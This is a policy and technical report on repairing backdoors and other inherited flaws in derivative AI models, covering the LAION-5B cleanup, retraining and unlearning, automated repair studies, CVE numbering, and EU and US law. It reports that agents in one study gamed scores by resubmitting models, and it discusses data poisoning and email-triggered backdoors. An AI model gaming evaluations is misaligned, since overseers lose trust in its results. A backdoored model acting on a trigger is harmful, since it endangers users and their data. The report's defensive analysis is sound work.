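Suppose a base model has 1,000 derivatives. If 60% of their pages name the base model, 80% of those have an owner who still reads messages, and half of those owners act, the warning leads to 240 repairs (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5) and 760 derivatives stay as they are. These shares are illustrative, but the real ones would probably fall with each generation, since documentation tends to disappear as developers reuse models.

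Removing a model from one website can also prompt people to copy it to another. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed them. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Most integrators would be glad to get rid of a backdoor, but a flawed model that is popular for other reasons could spread in the same way.

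### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION, a non-profit research group, published LAION-5B, an index of links to about 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some remained.

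Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly compared image fingerprints with lists kept by child-protection organisations, so his team didn't have to view the images. The search found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began in about September 2023, but LAION (2024) says it learned of the findings from the press one day before the report came out in December. It withdrew the dataset immediately and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION argued that the researchers should have told it first, to give it time to act before the news spread. The complaint is reasonable, although the researchers were reporting the links to child-protection organisations to get the images taken down.

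In August 2024 LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the old index against more than 16 million hashes and removing 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. Many of those links probably no longer worked, so the number of illegal images still online was lower. LAION could run this check because it had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 to stop attackers from substituting poisoned ones.

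Anyone with an old copy, or a smaller dataset made from it, could compare it with the new index and delete any entries missing from the index. The comparison would not reveal which links led to illegal images, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries. This cleanup depends on people knowing about the problem and choosing to act. In its case study *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), the child-safety non-profit Thorn describes finding what appeared to be the original dataset still on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

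Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, remained on Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models.

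Thorn found no sign that other sites, such as GitHub and Civitai, had removed the model. By early 2025 Hugging Face again hosted a copy, which was downloaded more than three million times a month. Hobbyists had also trained many derivatives on adult content, and Thorn reported that these were still the most popular tools among offenders.

These findings don't show how much the illegal images contributed to what the model could do. Thorn notes that a model can also produce abuse imagery by combining what it learned from adult content and from ordinary pictures of children, so a model retrained on an index without the 2,236 links might still be able to produce it. LAION's stricter version of the new index, which also leaves out most adult images, should reduce that risk further.

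### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering at the point of use | Can block a known trigger or output | Low, and ready within hours or days | Leaves the flaw in the weights |
| Further fine-tuning | Good for faults that developers can measure, mixed for backdoors | From under an hour on one chip for a small model | May only weaken or hide the behaviour |
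| Targeted unlearning | Suppresses the behaviour in tests, but later training can often restore it | Similar to fine-tuning, plus examples of what to remove and keep | Looks more complete than it is |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Strongest in principle if developers remove the cause from the data | From repeating the fine-tuning to repeating nearly the whole run | Needs a clean checkpoint and a known cause |

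Filtering is the best first response because it gives the integrator time to work on a lasting fix. The integrator adds software that rejects prompts containing the trigger or checks the model's answers. A filter that looks only for the exact trigger may miss a fragment that still sets off the flaw. A filter also protects only the product that uses it, and someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it out.

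Retraining from a checkpoint means going back to weights saved before the flaw entered, removing the bad data and repeating the rest of the run. If the flaw came from a small fine-tuning dataset, the developer repeats only the fine-tuning. If it came from poisoned documents scattered at random through pretraining, an earlier checkpoint saves very little. With n such documents, the model meets the first one, on average, after this fraction of the run:

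t = 1 / (n + 1)

If 250 harmful documents are spread evenly through the pretraining data, the first appears about 0.4% of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of pretraining to avoid them all. A checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through would already have been trained on about 25 of them. An integrator normally has neither the checkpoints nor the data, so it depends on the base model's developer for this repair and has to redo its own fine-tuning afterwards.

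Targeted unlearning trains a model to lose one ability or piece of knowledge while keeping the rest. A developer might penalise the model for giving the unwanted answers and reward it for matching its old answers on everything else. This takes far less compute than retraining, but a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain what is needed to produce it.

### Does a removed behaviour return?

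In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that planted backdoors could survive the safety training of the time. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier, further training removed some backdoors and left others intact, depending on the flaw and the repair.

Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested whether unlearning removes information from a model or only hides it. They made models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained them on some of those facts and asked about the others. If the information had been removed, the retraining should not have helped with the other facts. But the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information.

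Two studies from 2025 suggest that repairs can be made more durable, but with far more resources. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, partly scrambled the weights of a copy, and trained that copy on the unlearned model's answers. This made the removed ability much harder to restore. The method took 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch on filtered data. It also relies on distillation, which can pass on other hidden traits.

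In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing subject, far more than models repaired after training did. Both studies removed knowledge or skills rather than backdoors, so they support retraining on clean data only indirectly. They also tested deliberate attempts to restore what had been removed. An integrator's ordinary fine-tuning is milder, but it could still bring back a suppressed behaviour by accident.

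### Automated repair

When developers can measure a fault, they can try many repairs and keep the one that works best. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study, carried out at Anthropic, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in data.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions, and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

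closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the test results for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that improved two tests and left a third unchanged scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

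The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

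The cost matters more for repair. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips for training, so five agents working for the maximum 48 hours would cost about $960. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

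Another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the results better. The agents need a test that detects the fault, and nobody can write one for a flaw they don't know about. Once an auditor has found a backdoor and its trigger, a developer could write such a test, but the study didn't include planted backdoors. It also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

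A good score can also be luck. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. Developers should keep a separate set of tests for the final check and never use it to choose between repairs.

### Numbering flaws in software and models

Software suppliers have an established way to announce flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each one a unique number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE runs it with support from CISA. A typical case goes like this:

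1. The finder tells the supplier privately, and they agree on when to publish.
2. An organisation authorised by the CVE Program, often the supplier itself, assigns a number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a serious flaw in the logging package Log4j.
3. The supplier prepares a fix and publishes a record that names the affected versions.
4. Other databases add details such as a severity score, and companies check the record against their SBOMs.

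Experts disagree about whether model weights should get such numbers. Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the real vulnerabilities usually lie in the software that loads and uses a model. For instance, if an assistant obeys a malicious email and deletes files, its developer can remove the application's permission to delete. Members of a CVE working group on AI took a similar view of most problems, according to minutes from the CVE Board.

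*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, adds that models behave probabilistically, which makes it hard to tell whether a flaw is present. One flaw may also affect many suppliers, who then have to coordinate. The security company Zafran, by contrast, argues that the lack of common identifiers slows repairs because researchers describe the same problem in different ways. Zafran has a commercial interest, but inconsistent descriptions are a real obstacle for an integrator trying to work out whether two warnings concern the same backdoor.

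Nvidia's argument is convincing for a model that sometimes gives bad advice, but weaker for a backdoor. A backdoor with a known trigger is in a particular weights file, so anyone with the file can reproduce it, and updating the surrounding software doesn't remove it. An identifying number would give integrators something to search for.

The harder problem is saying which models the number covers. A software record can list affected versions, but every fine-tuned model has its own hash and may still contain the backdoor. A useful record would list the hashes that testers have found affected, those they have found clean, and known derivatives that nobody has tested. Keeping this list current for a popular model would take a lot of work.

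The CVE Program is already under strain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), a Cisco engineer forecasts about 70,000 new records in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025. This growth is a reason to limit CVE numbers for models to flaws that others can reproduce in a named file, and to record general complaints about a model's behaviour in a separate database.

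### The EU's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software, to report certain security problems. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives two triggers: a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines are:

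| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month |

The manufacturer reports once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the national cybersecurity response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

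Suppose an integrator sells an office assistant in the EU, built on someone else's base model. On 5 October the model's developer warns the integrator of a backdoor that makes the assistant send files to an outside address. Nobody knows of any attack that has used it. The integrator should start the six steps at once, but this reporting duty does not apply, because it covers only vulnerabilities that someone is already exploiting. The Act's other duties, such as handling known vulnerabilities, may still apply.

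At 2 p.m. on 12 October, the integrator learns from logs that an outsider used the trigger to steal a customer's files. The early warning is now due by 2 p.m. on 13 October and the full notification by 2 p.m. on 15 October. If a fix becomes available on 30 October, the final report is due by 13 November. Retraining a model could take months, which would make the final report due much later.

Some cases are less clear, such as when an attacker has used the backdoor only against another company's product built on the same model. If an intruder planted the backdoor by breaking into the integrator's own systems, that could count as a severe incident even if nobody has used the trigger. The first warning is due within 24 hours, so an integrator should decide in advance who will judge such cases.

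The reporting period also starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. An attack through a backdoor may look like ordinary use, so an integrator that keeps poor logs may never learn of it and so never have to report it. Because reports go to the authorities, the integrator still has to warn the base model's developer, who can more easily reach other companies using the same weights.

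## What regulators require and could require

The EU's reporting duty begins only after someone has exploited a flaw. Other rules apply earlier, when a developer documents a model, a manufacturer chooses components or a government agency buys software. Legislators wrote most of these rules to address other problems, such as copyright and data security, so they cover lineage unevenly.

For example, a small firm might fine-tune a backdoored open-weight base model on answers that a second model wrote and a third model filtered. An integrator then builds the result into an office assistant. To act on a warning about any of the three models, the integrator has to know that the firm used it.

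### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU, even for free. Article 53 requires providers to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
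- tell integrators what the model can do, what its limits are, and what type of data it learned from and where that data came from
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that an integrator's own risk assessment depends heavily on how complete these documents are. The Act's list of information for integrators doesn't specifically include the name of the base model. A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap with a documentation form in which providers state which general-purpose models they modified or fine-tuned. In the synthetic data section of the European Commission's template for the public summary, providers name the general-purpose models that generated the data. The template has no dedicated field for models that only filtered or graded data.

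Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

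Teichmann explains that the exemption moves the burden to whoever deploys the model because a developer that gives away its weights can't control how others use them. This reasoning suits misuse better than hidden flaws, because the developer still knows more than anyone else about the training data. Open models, which the exemption covers, are also the easiest for other developers to copy and fine-tune.

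A firm that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A base model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, which is 50,000 times too little.

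The small firm in the example would therefore almost certainly not become a provider, and neither would an attacker who planted a backdoor by fine-tuning. In one experiment described earlier, 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant one. The amount of compute used in training is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. Teichmann suggests that regulators could consider the change in behaviour instead. That would fit the risk better, but a firm would have to test its model thoroughly just to find out whether the duties applied. It would be simpler to make all modifiers name the parent model and describe their changes, however much compute they used. The Act already takes a similar approach to modifiers that become providers, by letting their documentation concentrate on what they changed.

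On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an online interface or other technical means, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

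The power to evaluate models is the most relevant to hidden flaws because it lets officials examine more than the provider's documentation. But officials face the same limits as any other auditor. An order to recall open weights also won't affect copies people have already downloaded. Providers pay for the documentation, while the public pays much of the cost of official evaluations.

### California's training-data law

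California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians and has no compute threshold. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the small firm in the example would probably have to publish something if it offered its model in California.

The law requires a high-level summary of the training datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or processed them. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data, but it doesn't have to name the model that produced the data.

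| What the integrator needs to know | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model the firm started from | In the voluntary form, if the firm counts as a provider | No specific requirement |
| Which model wrote the answers | In the public summary, if the firm counts as a provider | Only that the firm used synthetic data |
| Which model filtered them | No dedicated field | A general description of the processing |

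California's law covers more firms than the EU's, but the EU's requires developers to disclose more of what an integrator would need. An integrator couldn't rely on either law to get all three names. Developers bear the cost of writing the summaries.

### Product security: the Cyber Resilience Act

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, don't compromise a product's security. They will also need an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components. They don't have to publish it, but the authorities can ask to see it.

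A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must deal with it in its own product and tell whoever makes or maintains the component. This duty could help with inherited flaws because the maker or maintainer is best placed to alert other users.

It is unclear whether model weights count as a component. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers that code loads and multiplies, so a manufacturer could argue that they are data rather than code. But the Act requires the product as a whole to be secure. If a backdoor in the weights makes an assistant leak files, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the product met this requirement. The definition therefore matters more for whether the SBOM has to list the model than for whether the manufacturer has to deal with the flaw.

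Online services raise a separate question. The Act covers remote data processing if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Applied to the office assistant, this gives roughly the following results:

| How customers get the assistant | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A program with the weights included | The program is covered, but the weights' status as a component is unclear |
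| An app that relies on the manufacturer's own servers | The app and the necessary server software are covered |
| An app that calls another company's model online | The app is covered, but the model's status is doubtful |
| A website used only through a browser | Generally outside the Act |

Two customers could therefore use the same flawed model, one through an app and the other through a browser, with different legal protection.

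Due diligence is also of limited use against a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. Typical checks include whether a component receives regular updates and whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it. A well-maintained model with a hidden flaw would pass both. The manufacturer pays for these checks, even for components that volunteers give away, because developers of non-commercial open-source software mostly fall outside the Act.

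### Government purchasing

A government can also set terms as a customer. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, put a clause on large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. It is a deviation from the agency's existing rules, issued ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main deadlines for telling the agency about problems and changes:

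| Event | Deadline for the contractor |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days before the change |
| Model provider announces that it is retiring a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Incident affecting government data in the model | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

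The first deadline is the most useful against inherited flaws because it gives the agency a month to test the new model and ask about its lineage. But a supplier might retrain a model on new data, keep its name and treat the change as a routine update.

Contractors must pass some of the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data. If the integrator in the example sold its assistant to an agency, those terms wouldn't bind the company that published the base model, which never sees the agency's data and may have no contract with the integrator. Legal 500 notes that contractors remain responsible even when they don't control the model and must rely on its provider for the information they have to report.

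Contractors must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This rule could draw attention to a model like DeepSeek-R1, which wrote less secure code for politically sensitive projects. It might not cover the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because a foreign government may not have asked for any changes to the Llama model itself.

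Earlier drafts went further. The March 2026 draft would have made contractors disclose how developers trained their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), and would have banned AI components from outside the US. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban in June after industry objected. The June draft also exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Legal 500 and MeriTalk summaries of the final version mention no general duty to disclose training methods.

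The clause also does not cover generated code. It applies to contractors that deliver a language model to the government, so a contractor that uses a coding assistant to write an ordinary payroll program would normally fall outside it. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete any fine-tuned weights it made for the government, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This protects government data, but if somebody later finds a flaw in the base model, investigators can no longer test the version the agency used. An agency could keep its own secure copy for such tests.

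Contractors pay for compliance in the first instance and will probably include some of the cost in their prices.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

An audit can establish whether a developer's documents are true. Most American audit measures concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models. These measures build on safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks. By August 2026, three states had passed laws requiring such frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

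Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An audit based on a safety framework compares what the developer does with what it promised. The auditor would have a clear reason to examine training lineage or the use of AI in development only if the framework committed the developer to recording them. A developer with a framework about weapons and cyberattacks could pass the audit without anyone checking which model wrote the training data.

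Two California bills, as first proposed in 2025, deal mainly with auditors. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify models whose developers volunteer. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. Neither would require audits or specify a test of lineage. They could still improve later audits, since an integrator has little reason to trust an auditor that depends on the developer for most of its income.

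In September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could ask about lineage, but the accord doesn't require it.

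Congress may replace some of the state laws. A draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would require independent safety audits but override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Anthropic has circulated a draft that calls for independent evaluation of the most powerful models and would also override certain state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

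None of these measures would help the integrator in the example much. An audit might cover the base model if a frontier developer had trained it, but not the small firm's version. Extending full audits to every fine-tuned model is unrealistic, given how many there are on Hugging Face alone.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Its October 2026 proposal would let the US government see this work more closely, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). ARI had set out a detailed disclosure scheme in August.

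The August scheme covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would work like the reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator:

1. Each developer files a confidential report every quarter on how far it has automated its AI research.
2. The report gives figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.
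3. If automation changes materially between reports, the developer files another within four business days of discovering the change.
4. The developer keeps internal records, which government examiners or accredited auditors can inspect if a report raises concerns.
5. The government publishes combined figures, and developers publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

Suppose a report shows that AI agents prepared most of a model's training data and that people examined 1% of it. A regulator would learn that human review was unlikely to catch a rare problem, but not whether there was one. Even complete review might miss a trait like the owl preference. The internal records could be more useful than the percentages. If investigators later found a flaw in one of the agents, they could use records that named its exact model version to find which datasets and code it had worked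 on.

ARI does not estimate how much reporting would cost or how many flaws it would prevent. The spending threshold limits the burden to wealthy companies, but it leaves out the many smaller developers that fine-tune their models.

OpenAI has proposed a bigger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the centre would also measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems' contribution to building better AI systems. This overlaps with ARI's aim, but measuring how fast AI speeds up research doesn't record which model influenced which.

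### Passing information to derivative models

The proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act more directly addresses the loss of documentation when developers reuse models. Developers who build on a covered base model would have to link to its disclosures, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. They would also have to meet the rules for any significant changes or retraining they do themselves.

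In the example, the integrator would learn from the link where the small firm's model came from. The integrator could also use it to find warnings added after the firm downloaded the weights, if the base model's developer kept its page up to date. The bill would require summaries of training data sources, but a summary could omit the name of the model that filtered the data.

The bill exempts "fully open-source" models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. If that exemption covered many popular base models, some links would have no disclosures to point to. The separate AI Systems Transparency Act would cover both open and closed models and require updates after substantial changes, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. Its disclosures focus more on the data that models collect and their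 safeguards than on which models they were built from.

The Trump administration has also discussed making US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as an attempt to discourage use of the models without restricting them. Under such a rule, Airbnb's customers would learn that its service agent runs on Qwen. But because the rule would cover only Chinese models, an American model with a serious backdoor wouldn't need a notice. The rule would also have to specify whether a model fine-tuned from a Chinese one, such as Cursor's Composer 2, counts as Chinese.

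Sites that host models could enforce a more general rule at the moment of upload. A regulator could require them to:

- ask for each model's parent and hash, and accept "unknown" as an answer
- show a serious warning about a base model on the pages of its declared derivatives
- send the warning to accounts that downloaded the affected files
- preserve a withdrawn model's hash and lineage record, so that people can still identify copies.

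The platform would pay to build this system, and uploaders would spend a few minutes on each model. One platform could reach thousands of developers who would never read a regulator's guidance. The obvious weakness is that uploaders could make false declarations. The simulations described earlier also suggest that rules of this kind work much better when they cover nearly every model. The rules would miss closed services and files that people share privately. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to deal with notices of illegal content, but a model with a hidden flaw isn't necessarily illegal.

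### Should disclosure and audits be mandatory?

Voluntary disclosure has been unreliable. Transparency about foundation models (large base models) declined in 2025 after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Developers have little incentive to disclose more, because they pay for the documentation and risk exposing a mistake, while much of the benefit goes to integrators they may never deal with. Integrators that have no contract with the developer can't negotiate for the model's records.

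Trade secrets are a serious objection to publishing everything. At the end of 2025 xAI challenged California's training-data law in court, arguing that the law forced it to reveal valuable information. How a company mixes its datasets may well be worth protecting, but the name of a model it used to filter web pages is usually less revealing. A regulator can also hold sensitive details in confidence, as ARI proposes.

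A narrower duty would reveal even less, keeping most of the lineage private until somebody needed it. When testers confirm a flaw in a model or dataset, the regulator could publish the name and hash of that model or dataset, and developers would have to report within a fixed time whether any of their models depend on it. Developers would need complete internal records to answer, so the law would also have to require them to keep those records.

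Much of the burden on small firms depends on how many different rules they face. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked for one federal transparency standard in place of several state ones. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would give small and new businesses a three-month grace period and access to an official with technical expertise. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because they can introduce or pass on a flaw as easily as large ones. Naming the parent model, giving its hash and listing the fine-tuning data would take a firm little time if it did so during training. Open developers often publish much of this already, so a short standard form would add less work for them than for developers that have kept no records.

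Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer can fill every field with vague text, or declare a false parent and expect nobody to check. If a regulator checks a share a of declarations, its test detects a share d of false ones, and the fine is F, a firm that lies faces an expected fine of

E = a × d × F

If regulators check 2% of declarations, detect 90% of the false ones they check, and impose a €1 million fine, the expected fine, E, is only €18,000. Checking 20% raises it to €180,000. Regulators could check base models more often than most other entries, because comparing weights takes little work. To check models that only filtered or graded data, they would have to inspect the developer's logs.

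Audits can become a formality too. ARI separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough. Under its plan, private auditors could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would decide whether the framework is adequate. Auditors' fees would pass through a government-run fund, and the plan would limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. These rules address auditors' incentives, but an independent auditor can still miss a backdoor.

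Current tests cannot certify that a model is free of hidden flaws, which is the main problem with making a clean audit a condition of sale. ARI acknowledges that there is no healthy market for private verification yet and wants government examiners to do the work first, but they would need the same scarce expertise as private auditors. Until the tests improve, a law could require auditors to publish their methods, the access they had and the hash of the model they examined, without requiring them to certify the model as free of hidden flaws.

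The immaturity of current tests is a weaker argument against requiring records than against requiring the tests themselves. If the developer has kept the weights, training data and logs, an auditor can run a better test two years later. If the developer never recorded which models it used, later tests are unlikely to recover the full list.

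## Liability when an inherited flaw causes harm

Regulators can make a firm keep records, but they can't list every check that might reveal a hidden flaw. Liability law makes somebody pay after a flaw causes harm, and leaves each firm to decide which checks are worth their cost. Much depends on whether the injured person must prove that somebody was careless.

Under fault-based liability, which lawyers in English-speaking countries call negligence, the injured person must prove that a firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution for which

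c < p × L

where c is the cost of the precaution, p is how much it would lower the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause €5 million of harm, and an audit costs €20,000. An audit that finds 60% of such flaws would prevent €30,000 of expected harm (0.01 × 0.6 × €5 million), so skipping it is careless. One that finds only 22% would prevent €11,000, so a sensible firm could skip it, and the injured person would get nothing. Fault-based liability therefore protects people least against the flaws that are hardest to find.

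Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the firm was. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

### One flaw and four parties

Suppose A publishes a model's weights for free. B fine-tunes the model and sells it to C, which builds it into a home controller that runs the water heater and backs up the household's photos. None of them knows that A's weights contain a backdoor. The controller reads out an email containing the backdoor's trigger and overrides its temperature limit, and the hot water scalds D. In another version, the controller deletes D's photos instead.

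*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable to people harmed by defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older ones stay under a 1985 directive. The original wording, "after 9 December 2026", would have left products placed on the market that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

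The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it also covers software that people use only through a browser. D can claim for the burn, lost income and any medically recognised psychological harm. D can also claim the cost of restoring the photos, but there may be no loss to claim if a free backup exists. If the backdoor had copied the photos to a stranger, D would have to rely on data protection law, because the Directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaks.

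C is the easiest to sue. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it chose to build into its product, and C can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale. C is still liable if a criminal sent the email to exploit the backdoor. A court may reduce the award if D carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

D can also sue B, which made the defective component. B has a defence if it can prove that C's design caused the defect. B might argue that C should never have let a language model control the water temperature without an independent cut-off.

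B's position is less clear if A is a company that had already put the model on the market. Anyone who substantially modifies such a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee
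- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

This test looks at risk instead of compute, so fine-tuning that falls far below the AI Act's threshold could still make B liable.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. That rule makes more sense for a car with new brakes than for a neural network. If B used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, it could argue that the backdoor lies in those weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the argument would be harder to make even if the backdoor worked the same way. A court might also decide that B developed a new product and sold it under its own name, which would make B an ordinary manufacturer without this defence.

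Whether D can sue A depends on why A published the weights. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that shares a research model would normally be exempt, but a company would not be if it charges for the model or takes users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service is harder to classify, because free supply can still be commercial.

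A commercial publisher might instead argue that weights are not a product. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention AI systems but not models, and they exclude mere "information". The argument looks weak once C has built the weights into a device, because the Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible".

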